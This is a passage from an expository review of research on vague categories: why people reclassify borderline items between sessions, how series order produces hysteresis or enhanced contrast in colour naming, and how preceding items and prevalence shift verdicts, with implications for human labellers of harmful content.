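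The 73% figure makes criterion changes sound more common than they were, because each student could switch in any of six categories. Students switched in 67 of the 360 combinations of student and category, or about 19%. If each combination had an independent 19% chance of a switch, 71% of students would switch at least once. In four fifths of the cases where a student changed an answer within a category, the student stayed in the same group. Variation in the student's threshold or impressions of single items is enough to explain those changes.

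Verheyen and colleagues also warn that their figures probably overstate how common criterial vagueness is, because they chose only categories for which earlier studies had found two groups. This division appeared in five of the eight ordinary categories and six of the ten ad hoc categories in those studies.

### Could the sorting itself produce the switches?

A student with a fixed criterion could still appear to switch if the model put her in the wrong group in one of the two sessions. If this error has probability w in each session, the rate of false switches is 2w(1 − w), by the same reasoning as for changed answers. An error rate of about 10% would produce the observed 19% switch rate.

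A small example shows how such errors can arise. Suppose only chess, darts and hiking distinguish the two groups of sports judges. Members of the competition group have an 80% probability of saying yes to chess, 80% to darts and 20% to hiking. In the effort group these probabilities are reversed. The groups are the same size, and no one changes her criterion.

A member of the competition group will look like a member of the effort group if she gives an atypical answer to at least two of the three items. The probability of this is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or 10.4%. Even if nobody changed her criterion, 18.6% of people would seem to switch groups between two sessions, which matches the observed rate.

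The rate of false switches falls with more such items, to 11% with five and 4% with nine. The real lists had 20 to 24 items, but only those that the two groups treat differently help to tell the groups apart. The error rate therefore depends on how many of those items there were and how strongly the groups differed on them.

In their defence, Verheyen and colleagues report that students who switched mostly had a high probability of belonging to one group in one session and a low probability in the other. If the model had been unable to place them clearly in either group, the probabilities would have been closer to 50%. But this does not rule out false switches. In the three-item example, a person who gives two untypical answers has an 80% probability of belonging to the wrong group, and one who gives three has over 98%.

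A simulation would be a better test. Researchers could use the strengths and thresholds estimated from the real data to generate two sessions of answers from simulated people with fixed criteria, then count how many seem to switch criteria. If the result were well below 19%, the difference would be evidence of real changes. Until then, it is reasonable to accept that some people change their criterion between sessions, but to treat 19% as an upper estimate for these six categories.

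### Which answers change together

The reason an answer changes affects whether other answers change with it. If a person's impression of a rug varies for reasons specific to the rug, we can't use her answer about it to predict how she will classify a television. But if she has become stricter about furniture in general, she is less likely to call either one furniture.

Suppose a labeller marks 100 borderline messages as harmful or harmless, and each has a 50% chance of being marked harmful. If chance acts on each message separately, she will usually mark between 40 and 60 as harmful. Now suppose she is strict on half of her working days, when each message has a 70% chance of being marked harmful, and lenient on the others, when the chance is 30%. Each message still has a 50% chance overall, and if she labels them again on another randomly chosen day, she can still expect to change half of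 her labels. But she will now mark about 70 messages as harmful on a strict day and about 30 on a lenient one, and averaging repeated labels from the same day would not remove this difference.

The reclassification rate is the same in both cases, so a researcher has to look at which answers change and in which direction.

| What varies | Which answers change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Impressions of single items | Scattered items near the threshold | Both, without a pattern |
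| The threshold | Many items near the threshold | All towards yes or all towards no |
| The criterion | Items that score differently on the two properties | Some towards yes, others towards no |

In the sports example, raising the threshold from 5 to 7 in March would exclude chess without admitting hiking, whereas changing the weights both excludes chess and admits hiking. The number of activities a person calls sports may then stay the same, so a researcher who checks only this total can miss a complete change of criterion.

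The direction of change needs to be checked for each person separately. In the larger experiment by Hampton and colleagues, changes towards no and towards yes nearly balanced, which suggests that the group as a whole did not become much stricter or more lenient. But the totals could have looked the same if half of the students had become stricter and the other half more lenient.

If one person's answers all change in the same direction, this suggests that her threshold has shifted. If six answers change independently, and each is equally likely to change in either direction, the chance that all six go the same way is about 3%. A change of criterion is harder to detect, because the researcher has to know which items belong together. Without a theory of the category, the researcher needs answers from many people to work this out, which is why Verheyen and colleagues added their earlier data.

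### Slips of attention

Some changed answers are mere slips, such as a misread word or a wrong click. If a person gives the opposite of her intended answer with probability r, her chance of saying yes becomes

r + (1 − 2r) × p,

where p is the probability without slips. With a slip rate of 2%, the expected rate of change for the chair in the first example rises from 4% to 7%, while for the rug it stays at 47%. This is why a retest needs clear items. Hampton allowed for slips when he left out items with fewer than 5% yes answers in one of his analyses, since a few students may have accepted them through a lapse of concentration. The correlation between predicted and observed answers fell only from 0.93 to 0.90.

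Slips also differ from threshold shifts and changed criteria because they should not be more common near the threshold or change the answers to related items together. A student who accidentally rejects trout as a fish has no reason to reject salmon as well. But someone who stops paying attention altogether may answer yes to a whole page of items, which can look like a lowered threshold. Her answers for clear nonmembers distinguish the two, because a slightly lower threshold would not make her call a cucumber furniture.

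Response times provide further evidence. An accidental click on the wrong button should take about as long as a person's usual answer. But Koriat and Sorka found that the students in Haifa took 3.7 seconds on average to give their rarer answer to an item, compared with 3.2 seconds for their more frequent answer. The students also had to confirm each answer before it counted, so they had a chance to notice a wrong click.

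The delay was already present in the first round. Students took 6.1 seconds to give first answers that they repeated at most twice in the next six rounds, and 4.1 seconds to give those that they repeated at least three times. They were also less confident in the answers they seldom repeated, at 62 compared with 86. Accidental clicks are unlikely to explain this pattern. Distraction could also slow people down, but Koriat and Sorka removed each student's most extreme response times, about 3% of the total, before making these comparisons.

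## How direction of travel along a graded series moves the boundary

People sometimes change their answers because the items appear in a different order, which a researcher can control. A person who works through a row of colours from blue to green may stop saying "blue" at one shade, then start saying it again at a different shade on the way back through the same colours, even if only minutes have passed.

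A graded series leads in small steps from a clear member of a category to a clear nonmember. Philosophers call it a sorites series, after an ancient Greek puzzle. The philosopher Diana Raffman illustrates the puzzle with a row of people ranging from an adult of 35 to a juvenile of 14, each one day younger than the last, according to *Out of the blue*, U of T Mississauga's report on one of her lectures. A single day cannot turn an adult into a juvenile, so if the first person is an adult, the second must be too, and so must the third. After about 7,700 steps, the same reasoning makes the 14-year-old an adult.

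When people have to classify every item in a graded series in order, a task philosophers call a forced march, they change their answer at some point. That point may depend on which end of the series they started from.

### Three possible outcomes

Suppose a woman looks at 15 shades, numbered from 1 (clearly blue) to 15 (clearly green). When she sees them in random order, she calls 1 to 7 blue and 8 to 15 green. She then goes through them in numerical order, once from each end.

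| Outcome | Starting from blue, first shade she calls green | Starting from green, first shade she calls blue |
|---|---|---|
| Hysteresis | 10 | 5 |
| Fixed boundary | 8 | 7 |
| Enhanced contrast | 6 | 9 |

A person who classifies a graded series in order may keep the starting category longer than she would in random order (hysteresis) or leave it earlier (enhanced contrast). If her boundary is fixed, she switches categories at the same point in either direction.

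Shades 6 to 9 receive both answers under both hysteresis and enhanced contrast. If she started from blue one week and from green the next, she would reclassify four of the 15 shades (27%) under either effect, so the reclassification rate can't be used to tell them apart. If she started from blue both times, she would reclassify none and look perfectly consistent. An ordinary retest uses random orders, which prevent a steady bias in one direction but also make it impossible to detect one.

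### Early experiments with colour names

In 1979 Kalmus published a study in which people named light whose wavelength changed gradually. The light came from a monochromator, an instrument that isolates a narrow band of wavelengths. Both the colour names and the instrument's settings depended on the direction in which the wavelength had been changing. The effect on the names was enhanced contrast.

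Later work by Raffman and the colour-vision specialists Delwin Lindsey and Angela Brown of Ohio State University suggested the opposite. In their pilot experiment, participants saw patches one at a time from a series that ran from clear blue to clear green. They could answer "blue", "green" or "?", the last for patches that neither name seemed to fit (Égré 2009, *Soritical Series and Fisher Series*). Raffman interprets "?" to mean "borderline".

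When participants had just changed from "blue" to "green", the experimenters reversed the series and showed them the previous patch again. Participants now called it green, although they had called it blue a few seconds earlier. Égré reports that the switches from blue to green and from green to blue came at significantly different points, both for individuals and for the group. Where people moved to "?" also depended on the direction.

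These reversals are hard to attribute to forgetting or new information, since so little time had passed. However, in *Vagueness, Hysteresis, and the Instability of Color* (2017), Raffman writes that the experiment revealed both hysteresis and enhanced contrast, and that the hysteresis is "only part of the story". The description of people turning back could, on its own, make the evidence for hysteresis seem simpler than it is. Raffman gives a fuller account in her 2014 book, *Unruly Words*.

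### A search for hysteresis that found the opposite

In *Vagueness and Order Effects in Color Categorization*, Égré, de Gardelle and Ripley (2013) looked for hysteresis in two experiments, with 19 and 26 participants. They used coloured squares from a green-blue series and a yellow-orange series, each with 15 shades. The squares appeared in order from one end, in order from the other end, or in random order, and each participant made 1,440 judgments.

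The researchers found enhanced contrast instead, meaning that people left their starting category early. This happened both when participants chose between two colour names and when they answered yes or no about a single name. In the second experiment, on a scale from 0 at one end of the series to 1 at the other, people coming from the low end switched at an average of 0.48 in one comparison and 0.47 in another. People coming from the high end switched at 0.52 and 0.54.

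Fifteen shades have 14 steps between them, so one step is about 0.07 on this scale. The two directions differed by about 0.6 of a shade (0.04 × 14) in the first comparison and about one shade (0.07 × 14) in the second. The shift in the invented example above was four shades.

In a run through all 15 shades, a shift of 0.6 to one shade changes 0.6 to one answer on average, or 4% to 7% of the run. These changes all fall near the middle, so if a researcher used only the five middle shades, the same shift would affect roughly 11% to 20% of the answers.

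The result deserves some weight because it went against what the researchers were looking for. Four years earlier, Égré had used hysteresis as a starting point for a theory of borderline cases. The groups were small (19 and 26 people), but each person made many judgments, so the individual estimates are fairly precise. The main uncertainty is how much other people would differ from these participants.

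Participants showed no corresponding order effect when they matched the squares to visible colour samples instead of naming them. This suggests that the shift has to do with applying a word and not simply with seeing a sequence of colours, but it does not exclude a perceptual cause. If a run of blue squares makes everything afterwards look slightly greener, the samples will look greener too, so the match will not change. Naming is more susceptible to such a change because the person has no visible sample that changes along with the square.

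### Why the experiments may disagree

The pilot experiment reversed the series after a person switched categories, while the 2013 experiments compared runs that started from opposite ends. A person who classified in the same way throughout could show hysteresis in the first procedure and enhanced contrast in the second.

Suppose two such habits affect the woman in the example. A run of one colour makes the next shade look less like that colour, which moves her boundary two shades towards her starting point. She is also reluctant to change the answer she has just given, which moves the boundary one shade back. Together, the habits make her switch one shade early in either direction, a pattern called enhanced contrast. She first says "green" at shade 7 instead of shade 8 when she starts from blue, and first says "blue" at shade 8 instead of shade 7 when she starts from green.

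The experimenter now sends her back towards blue from shade 7, just after her first "green". She has seen mostly blue shades, so the contrast still favours green, and her reluctance to change her answer now favours green too. She calls shades 6 and 5 green and returns to "blue" only at shade 4. A researcher who observed only this part of the session would report hysteresis.

If something like this happens, the two results measure different things. Runs from opposite ends measure the effect of contrast minus the effect of reluctance, while turning people back measures mainly the effect of reluctance. Testing the explanation would require running both procedures with the same people and the same colours.

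The "?" option may also matter. Suppose a participant starting from blue answers "blue" up to shade 6, "?" for shades 7 to 9, and "green" from shade 10 up. Starting from green, she answers "green" down to shade 9, "?" for shades 8 to 6, and "blue" from shade 5 down.

| What the researcher counts | Starting from blue | Starting from green | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first shade that loses the starting name | 7 | 8 | Enhanced contrast |
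| The first shade that gets the other name | 10 | 5 | Hysteresis |

Her answers are the same in both rows. She drops the old name early and adopts the new one late, so whether she switches early or late depends on which of these the researcher counts as the switch. In a task with only two names, she would have to do both at once.

People may also notice where the series is heading. Psychophysicists, who study how sensations depend on physical stimuli, have long known that people judging a steadily changing stimulus make two opposite errors. Some keep repeating an answer out of habit, and others change it too soon because they expect a change. People who have gone through a series many times, as the participants in 2013 had, could well anticipate the switch. But they could also anticipate it in the matching task, where no order effect appeared. Anticipation can explain this difference between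 the tasks only if visible samples leave people with too little doubt for their expectations to affect their answers.

### What chance alone can imitate

Random variation can produce both patterns even if order has no effect. Suppose the woman's probability of saying "green" follows the S-shaped curve from the threshold model, with the boundary halfway between shades 7 and 8.

| Shade | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
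|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of "green" | 8% | 18% | 38% | 62% | 82% | 92% |

Each answer is independent of the others. When she starts from blue, she has several chances to say "green" before she reaches the boundary, and one "green" ends the run of blues. Her first "green" therefore comes at shade 7.2 on average, though a perfectly consistent person would say it at shade 8. When she starts from green, her first "blue" also comes early. Someone who measured only the first change in each run would find a gap of about 1.6 shades between the directions, which looks like enhanced contrast and is larger than the gap in the 2013 experiments.

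Measuring the switch from all the answers in a run removes this bias, because an early stray "green" then counts as only one answer among 15. The matching task also provides a partial check, because chance alone should produce a gap in both the naming and matching tasks, unless the participants were much more consistent at matching.

The experiment with reversals needs a similar check. If the woman first says "green" at shade 8 and then sees shade 7 again, she will call it green 38% of the time by chance, so only a higher rate would indicate hysteresis. The right test is to compare how often people call a patch green after turning back with how often they call the same patch green when the shades appear in random order.

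### Do small steps make people carry on?

The sorites puzzle depends on tolerance, the idea that a tiny difference between two items can't make a word apply to one and not the other. If people followed this idea, they should give more uniform answers when the steps in a series are smaller. Huang (2012) tested this prediction in *Manifestation of Vagueness in Language Use*, using an online questionnaire filled in by 40 native English speakers at Cambridge.

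Each task showed seven pictures: three clear examples of a description, one borderline case and three clear counterexamples. For instance, participants might see leaves that ranged from green to yellow and tick the ones they considered withered. Huang avoided colour words because they might have drawn attention to the colours themselves. The pictures differed in colour in three of the six tasks and in shape in the other three.

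Twenty people saw series with large steps and 20 saw series with steps half that size. Averaged over the six tasks, they ticked the pictures this often:

| Picture | Large steps | Small steps |
|---|---|---|
| Clearest example | 93% | 95% |
| Second example | 91% | 88% |
| Third example | 76% | 61% |
| Borderline case | 29% | 38% |
| Each counterexample | under 7% | under 7% |

Acceptance falls steeply around the borderline case, even with small steps. We would not expect this if people let the word spread along the series. Huang concludes that tolerance breaks down in practice. Huang also concludes that smaller steps made it break down earlier, because only 61% accepted the third example in the small-step series.

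The last conclusion is doubtful because the third example is a different picture in each series. With small steps, it is twice as close to the borderline case, so it should receive fewer ticks. Comparing neighbours is a fairer test of tolerance. Between the third example and the borderline case, acceptance drops by 47 percentage points with large steps and by 23 with small steps, so people did treat more similar neighbours more alike. The threshold model would predict this without any special rule about tolerance.

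Huang's experiment shows that people draw boundaries in a graded series, but it does not show how direction affects those boundaries, because all seven pictures were on the screen at once, in random order. One result suggests that the rest of a series matters. The second example in the series with small steps was as far from the borderline case as the third example in the series with large steps, yet 88% of people ticked it in one series and 76% in the other. Huang suggests that people took account of each picture's position among the alternatives. But different people judged the two series, so part of the gap may come from differences between the groups.

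### Contextualism: each verdict moves the boundary

Raffman's own explanation of the colour experiment is contextualist. Contextualists hold that what a vague word applies to can change with the circumstances in which someone uses it, including the judgments she has just made. *Vagueness without paradox* (Raffman, 1994) describes a series of 50 patches from red to orange. Two neighbouring patches may both look red when a person judges them as a pair, but look different when she judges each on its own.

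On this account, saying "green" at shade 8 of the blue-green series changes the speaker's state of mind and the range of shades that count as green for her. Raffman compares this to the sudden switch from seeing a duck to seeing a rabbit in the well-known duck-rabbit drawing. After the change, shade 7 counts as green too. The speaker never treats shade 7 as blue and shade 8 as green at the same time, so she can switch from "blue" to "green" without drawing a seemingly arbitrary boundary between neighbouring shades or having to defend where she switched.

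The reversals in the pilot experiment directly support this account. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Raffman uses them in *Unruly Words* to solve the puzzle of the forced march and to support her Multiple Range Theory. On this theory, a vague word has several equally permissible ranges of application, and competent speakers can move between them.

Contextualism explains enhanced contrast less well. A speaker who goes through the series once, without turning back, never has to judge shade 7 again after calling shade 8 green. Contextualism allows her to switch early, late or in the middle, so it is compatible with the 2013 results. But the idea that verdicts move the boundary doesn't explain why people coming from blue should switch earlier than people coming from green.

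The philosopher Jason Stanley raised a different objection. A speaker can point to successive patches in the series and say, "This one is blue, and so is that one, and so is that one." The word "blue" occurs only once, and in such sentences a context-dependent word normally keeps the same reference throughout. If a man says "I live here, and so does my brother", he means that they both live in the same place. So the boundary should not be able to move from one patch to the next. Raffman replied that the objection does not affect contextualist accounts in general. A contextualist can say that the meaning of "blue" stays the same and only the set of shades it applies to varies, but she must then explain how this variation differs from that of words like "here".

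Raffman later goes further and argues that order effects are necessary for people to apply vague words to properties that change continuously. She also uses these effects as evidence that colours are not physical properties of objects, since a patch changes from blue to green while its surface and the lighting stay the same. This argument works only if both verdicts are correct, and those who believe in a fixed boundary will answer that at least one was a mistake.

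### Strict and tolerant use

Égré, de Gardelle and Ripley explain their result with a theory that people can apply a vague word either strictly or tolerantly. A shade is strictly blue if every shade that is hard to tell apart from it is blue, and tolerantly blue if at least one such shade is blue. Suppose shades 1 to 7 are blue in the ordinary sense, the rest are green, and each shade is hard to tell apart only from itself and its immediate neighbours.

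| Use of the word | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1 to 6 | 9 to 15 |
| Ordinary | 1 to 7 | 8 to 15 |
| Tolerant | 1 to 8 | 7 to 15 |

Shades 7 and 8 are the borderline cases. Neither is strictly blue or strictly green, but both are tolerantly blue and tolerantly green. This could also explain why someone might accept "blue and not blue" for a shade near the boundary, since she need only apply both "blue" and "not blue" tolerantly.

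Enhanced contrast occurs if people apply the starting word strictly and the new word tolerantly. For example, someone who starts from blue might call shade 6 blue and shade 7 green, while someone who starts from green might call shade 9 green and shade 8 blue. Their switch points are two shades apart.

It is hard to explain why people would use the two words in this way. If they applied the starting word tolerantly instead, a person coming from blue would say "blue" up to shade 8 and a person coming from green would say "green" down to shade 7, which would be hysteresis. The definitions of strict and tolerant use therefore allow both hysteresis and enhanced contrast, and an extra rule is needed to determine which one occurs. Égré, de Gardelle and Ripley propose such a rule using optimality theory, a method from linguistics in which speakers choose the option that best satisfies a ranked list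 of preferences. Their ranking can reproduce enhanced contrast in naming, but they developed it after finding an effect they had not expected. Predicting the direction of the shift in a task that nobody has yet run would be a stronger test.

### A sharp boundary that nobody can locate

Égré points out that epistemicists, who hold that there is a last blue shade but nobody can identify it, can explain hysteresis. A person who has to answer without knowing where the boundary lies may repeat her last answer, to be safe, until she has a clear reason to change it. But Égré adds that this doesn't explain why she should prefer to be conservative.

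Enhanced contrast is harder to explain as playing safe. An epistemicist might say that people stop using "blue" as soon as they no longer know that a shade is blue. But if they must choose between two names, they then have to say "green", and they do not know that the shade is green either, so switching is no safer than staying with "blue".

A defender of sharp boundaries would do better to say that people's impressions change while the boundary stays fixed. If seeing several blue shades makes the next one look greener, its apparent colour will cross a fixed boundary early. As in the threshold model, a change in impressions leads to the same answers as a change in the boundary. Order effects therefore do not refute epistemicism, but they do count against the idea that a person applies a fixed boundary to unchanging impressions.

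### Borderline cases as ambiguous

Égré preferred another explanation of hysteresis in 2009. On this view, a middle shade has features that support both names, and people give most weight to those that favour the name they have been using. They switch names when the features that support the other name become too strong to ignore. *Perceptual Ambiguity and the Sorites* (Égré, 2011) develops this idea to show how people can treat neighbouring items alike and still change category between the two ends of the series.

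In 1967 the psychologist G. Fisher published 15 ambiguous drawings that change gradually from a man's face into a girl holding a mirror. Fisher showed them to 200 people in random order and asked what they saw first. Answers divided most evenly near the middle of the series. Even at the ends, some people saw the less obvious picture first, with 29 of the 200 seeing the girl in the first drawing and seven seeing the man in the last.

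As Égré acknowledges, a colour patch differs from Fisher's cards. A reddish orange looks like a mixture of red and orange, or something in between, and does not flip between the two while one looks at it. Fisher also showed his cards in random order, so they demonstrate an overlap between two ways of seeing, not an effect of direction.

Égré cites experiments on the effect of direction by Hock and colleagues, who used pairs of dots that flash alternately at opposite corners of a rectangle. People see the dots move either up and down or from side to side, and the shape of the rectangle affects which movement they are more likely to see. When the ratio of the rectangle's height to its width rose gradually from 0.5 to 2.0 or fell from 2.0 to 0.5, people tended to keep seeing the movement they had started with. Hock and colleagues considered this tendency, called hysteresis, to be perceptual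 because people were never in doubt about which movement they saw. People do hesitate over borderline colours, so a tendency to repeat an answer there could come from how they decide rather than what they see.

The 2013 results conflict with Égré's earlier explanation. If people gave more weight to whatever supports their current answer, they should have kept the starting colour name too long, but they dropped it early. Middle shades may still support both names, but people must use a different rule to choose between them, at least when they name colours in a one-way series.

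### Can changing answers explain contradictions?

Someone who says that a square is "blue and not blue" may not be contradicting herself. If the range of "blue" can change within seconds, it might also change within the sentence, so she could mean that the square is blue by one standard and not blue by another.

Ripley distinguishes inconstant language, whose use changes over time, from inconsistent language, which allows real contradictions. Some theorists explain puzzling statements about borderline cases by inconstancy and others by inconsistency. Ripley does not decide between these explanations, but tries to clarify what deciding would require.

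Order effects show that people can change their answers quickly, but not that they change standards between two words of one sentence. It would help to compare how often people accept "it is blue and it is not blue" and "it both is and isn't blue". The second sentence uses "blue" only once, so the word's range cannot shift between uses. If people accepted both sentences equally often, anyone who explains their acceptance by a shift in standards would have to explain how a single use of the word can involve two standards.

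If a middle shade really is both blue and not blue in the tolerant sense, a person who must choose one answer has grounds for either. She may then choose differently on different occasions without changing her view of the shade. Her answers would vary because she can give only one at a time, and "both blue and not blue" would be the more accurate report.

### How far the colour results generalise

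The 2013 experiments found enhanced contrast with more than one pair of colours and more than one way of asking the question. But colours differ from many other categories in that a viewer's eyes adapt to what she has been looking at, and a researcher can arrange shades along a single dimension in nearly equal steps.

Sports and furniture are much harder to arrange in a graded series than colours. Ranking activities by how competitive they are gives a different order from ranking them by how strenuous they are, and if a person changes her criterion halfway through, the series may no longer be graded for her in any useful sense. For a word like "harmful", a researcher could rewrite one message in 15 small steps from clearly harmless to clearly harmful, and test people in both directions. If they behaved as they do with colours, they would start calling the messages harmful slightly earlier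 when they began with the harmless ones.

The colour experiments give a reason to run that test, but not enough evidence to predict its result confidently. The moving dots produced hysteresis, while the colour names in the 2013 study produced enhanced contrast, so even the direction of the effect depends on the task. Most real collections also arrive in a mixed order, where the preceding item can affect a judgment without any steady movement along a series.

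## How earlier items and the frequency of a category change the next verdict

A moderator may read items in random order, and each item can affect her verdict on the next. Her verdict may shift away from the previous item, an effect called contrast, so that a mild insult seems harmless just after a death threat. It may also shift towards the previous item, an effect called assimilation, so that the same insult seems worse than it would on its own.

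Her verdicts can also change with the overall mix of items. If threats become rare, she may begin to count mild insults as harmful, regardless of which items she has just read.

### Contrast between successive tones

Stewart, Brown and Chater (2002), in *Sequence Effects in Categorization of Simple Perceptual Stimuli*, played ten tones to ten students at the University of Warwick. The lowest tone was 600 Hz, and each of the others was 1% higher than the one below it. The students had to learn that tones 1 to 5 belonged to one category and tones 6 to 10 to another. Each student classified 200 tones and saw the correct answer after every response.

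Tones 5 and 6 lie on either side of the category boundary. Students classified them more accurately after a distant tone from the other category than after a distant tone from the same category. For example, they misclassified tone 5 more often after tone 1, which makes tone 5 seem high, than after tone 10, which makes it seem low.

The average difference in accuracy was about 1.2 times its standard deviation across students. If the differences follow a normal distribution, roughly seven in eight people would show the effect. In a second experiment, 23 people classified semicircles that varied in size and in the angle of a line inside them. The difference in accuracy was about half as large but still statistically significant.

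Stewart and colleagues checked the other tones in the sequence and found no tendency to avoid giving the same answer twice in a row, which would also cause errors when two tones from one category follow each other. If anything, students repeated their answers slightly too often.

They propose that people classify a tone partly by comparing it with the one before. In the simplest version, a listener remembers only the previous tone and its category, and repeats that category if the new tone is close enough:

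chance of repeating the category = e^(−cd²)

Here d is the number of steps between the tones, and c determines how fast the chance falls with distance. The table uses the value of c that gives the most correct answers overall.

| Steps from the previous tone | Chance of repeating the category |
|---|---|
| 1 | 82% |
| 2 | 44% |
| 3 | 16% |
| 4 | 4% |

The listener also uses the direction of the change, since any tone lower than one in the lower category must also be in that category. She would classify 85% of a random sequence correctly without remembering where the boundary is. But she would classify tone 5 correctly only 4% of the time after tone 1, and 99% of the time after tone 10.

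The students showed a much smaller effect, so they probably also had some sense of each tone's actual pitch. They may have remembered more than one earlier tone as well. In *Sequence effects in the categorization of tones varying in frequency*, Stewart and Brown (2004) found that tones up to two places back affected the answer.

These categories were arbitrary, and the students had just learned them. People have used words like "blue" and "cat" for years, so they might have less need to compare items with each other.

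### Contrast with familiar words

Hampton, Estes and Simmons (2005), in *Comparison and Contrast in Perceptual Categorization*, tested how people apply familiar words, without telling them whether their answers were correct. They first showed each participant single squares ranging from blue to purple, to find the shade that the participant called blue about half the time. Participants then saw two squares side by side. In one experiment, 16 students in London said whether the left square, the right square, both or neither was blue.

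| Square beside the borderline shade | How often students called the borderline shade blue |
|---|---|
| Three steps bluer | 45% |
| One step bluer | 56% |
| The same shade | 60% |
| One step more purple | 63% |
| Three steps more purple | 72% |

The neighbouring square shifted students' answers about the borderline shade by 27 percentage points, but barely changed their answers about clear cases. They called the bluest shade blue at least 98% of the time, whatever was beside it.

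As with the graded colour series, a reclassification rate could miss this effect. If every student had the average probabilities in the table and judged the borderline shade twice, first beside the bluest square and then beside the purplest, about 52% of the answers would change. That is hardly more than the 50% expected if the bluest square appeared both times. However, 40% of all answers would change from "not blue" to "blue", and only 13% in the other direction.

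The same thing happened with computer-made blends of a cat photograph and a dog photograph. Twenty-three students in Georgia called the third of seven pictures a cat 33% of the time when it appeared beside the original cat, and 74% of the time when it appeared beside the original dog. Twenty-one of the students showed contrast overall.

Hampton and colleagues considered whether a purple square makes its neighbour look bluer. This does happen when one colour surrounds another, so they asked 16 students to watch a square for small changes of colour while a second colour also changed. When the second colour surrounded the square, students noticed 78% of the square's changes if the two colours changed in opposite directions, but only 45% if they changed in the same direction. When the two colours were in separate squares, as in the main experiments, students noticed 72% in both cases. The researchers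 concede that this does not completely rule out an effect in the eye, but such an effect would not easily explain the results with cats and dogs.

People might also want to give two different squares different names. To test this, Hampton and colleagues paired the blue-purple borderline shade with shades from purple to red. If students were avoiding using the same name for both squares, they should have called the borderline shade purple less often as its neighbour became purpler. Their answers showed no such trend.

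### How far the boundary moves

Hampton and colleagues suggest that people move their boundary part of the way towards the average of the items in front of them. A neighbouring purple item would move the boundary towards purple, so people would classify more shades as blue.

The size of this movement follows from their results. Let k be the fraction of the distance that the boundary moves towards the average of the two items. If the neighbour changes by one step, the average changes by half a step and the boundary by k/2. If the item itself changes by one step, its distance from the boundary changes by only 1 − k/2, because the boundary follows it a little. The item therefore matters more than its neighbour by a factor of

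(1 − k/2) / (k/2) = (2 − k) / k.

Changing the colour of the item affected the verdict about nine times as much as changing its neighbour's colour by the same amount. This gives k = 0.2, meaning that the boundary moved about a fifth of the way towards the average. For cats and dogs the factor was about four, which gives k = 0.4, so the boundary moved about two fifths of the way.

The squares appeared together, but labellers normally see one item at a time. In the first stage of their colour experiments, Hampton and colleagues had students judge single squares and found significant contrast with the preceding square.

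The evidence is mixed on whether an earlier item causes more contrast when it differs more from the current one. It did for pairs of squares, at least up to a point. But Stewart and Brown found that tones 1, 2, 3 and 4 all affected judgements of tone 5 about equally. Hampton and colleagues suggest that people can judge the size of a difference more easily when both items are visible. If so, a labeller who sees one message at a time might respond mainly to whether the previous message was better or worse, and less to how much better or worse it was.

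### When people show assimilation instead

Assimilation is common when people have to identify an item's exact position on a scale. If they see the first of ten lines and then the sixth, they tend to call the sixth "5", as if it were closer to the first. Stewart and colleagues describe an experiment in which people alternated between identifying tones and sorting them into two categories. Participants showed assimilation when identifying and contrast when sorting, which suggests that the effect does not depend only on how the tones sound.

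Whether items appear one after another or side by side can also affect the verdict. In research from 1987 cited by Hampton and colleagues, people judged a face more attractive after seeing an unattractive face, but less attractive when the two appeared together.

In their own experiments, Hampton and colleagues found very little assimilation, even between nearly identical shades. One reason may be that people rarely contradict the order of two visible squares. In almost 6,000 judgments of pairs, students called the bluer square purple and the purpler one blue only eight times. When a borderline shade appears beside a slightly bluer one, a student who decides that the bluer square is not blue has to say the same about the borderline shade. This pushes answers about the borderline shade away from blue and could hide a weak tendency to treat similar squares alike.

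### The previous verdict as a cause

A person's last verdict can also affect her next one, whatever the last item was. Someone who has just approved three applications may feel that a rejection is due. This is the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that a run of one outcome makes the other more likely. *Decision making under the Gambler's fallacy* (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, 2016) presents evidence of it from asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires.

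Contrast and the gambler's fallacy both make a rejection more likely after an approval, but for different reasons. If a judge has just approved a very weak application, contrast should make the next one look stronger, whereas the gambler's fallacy should make her more inclined to reject it. A researcher needs a measure of each application's strength, as well as the verdicts, to tell the two effects apart.

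Differences between judges can also hide either effect. If one judge approves 80% of cases, another approves 20%, and earlier cases influence neither, a researcher who pools their decisions will find that the chance of approval is 68% after an approval but only 32% after a rejection. The judges seem to repeat themselves because most approvals come from the lenient judge. The researcher therefore has to compare each judge's decisions with that judge's own average. Even then, the order of cases must be unrelated to their merits, because a court that hears similar cases together will rightly reach similar verdicts in a row.

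### Categories that widen when their members become rare

Contrast concerns one or two neighbouring items, but Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, studied what happens when one kind of item becomes rare over a long sequence. In their first experiment, 21 Harvard students saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and judged whether each was blue. For one group, half of the dots always came from the bluer half of the range. For the other, this share began at 50%, fell in stages after the first 200 dots, and was 6% from dot 351 onwards.

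Levari and colleagues then compared answers about the same colours in the first and last 200 trials. The group with a constant mix gave nearly identical answers. The group whose mix changed called more of the middle colours blue, including some they had earlier called not blue. Answers about the clearest colours changed little.

Six more experiments tested whether the effect would survive other conditions.

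| Judgment | People analysed | What Levari and colleagues changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue dots | 39 | Told people that blue dots would become rarer | "Blue" still widened |
| Blue dots | 91 | Asked some people to be consistent, and offered some of them a prize | "Blue" still widened |
| Blue dots | 37 | Reduced blue dots suddenly for some people | "Blue" still widened |
| Blue dots | 22 | Made blue dots more common, from 6% to 50% | "Blue" narrowed |
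| Threatening faces | 48 | Made threatening faces rarer | "Threat" widened |
| Unethical research | 84 | Made unethical proposals rarer | People rejected more ambiguous proposals |

In the experiment on consistency, the researchers told some students to do their best to give a colour the same answer if they saw it again. They gave others the same instruction and promised $10 to each of the five most consistent participants. Compared with no instruction, the coefficient for the effect was about 27% larger with the instruction alone and about 30% smaller with the instruction and the prize. These coefficients do not convert directly into a number of shades, but they suggest that the prize may have helped a little. A larger reward might help more, although people who get no information about their earlier answers may not notice that their boundary is moving.

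For the ethical judgments, students acted as members of a committee that approves research. They read 240 short proposals and approved or rejected each one. The researchers already had other people's ratings of how ethical each proposal was. An ambiguous proposal might involve giving people a plant that causes itching but is described as a natural remedy for it. As the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, students became more likely to reject ambiguous ones.

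This result extends the effect to moral verdicts on written cases, which are closer than judgments of colour to the verdicts in a labelled specification. But the comparison is between proposals with similar ratings, so it is less direct evidence than the dot experiments that one person's verdict on the same case changes. All seven experiments used students at one university.

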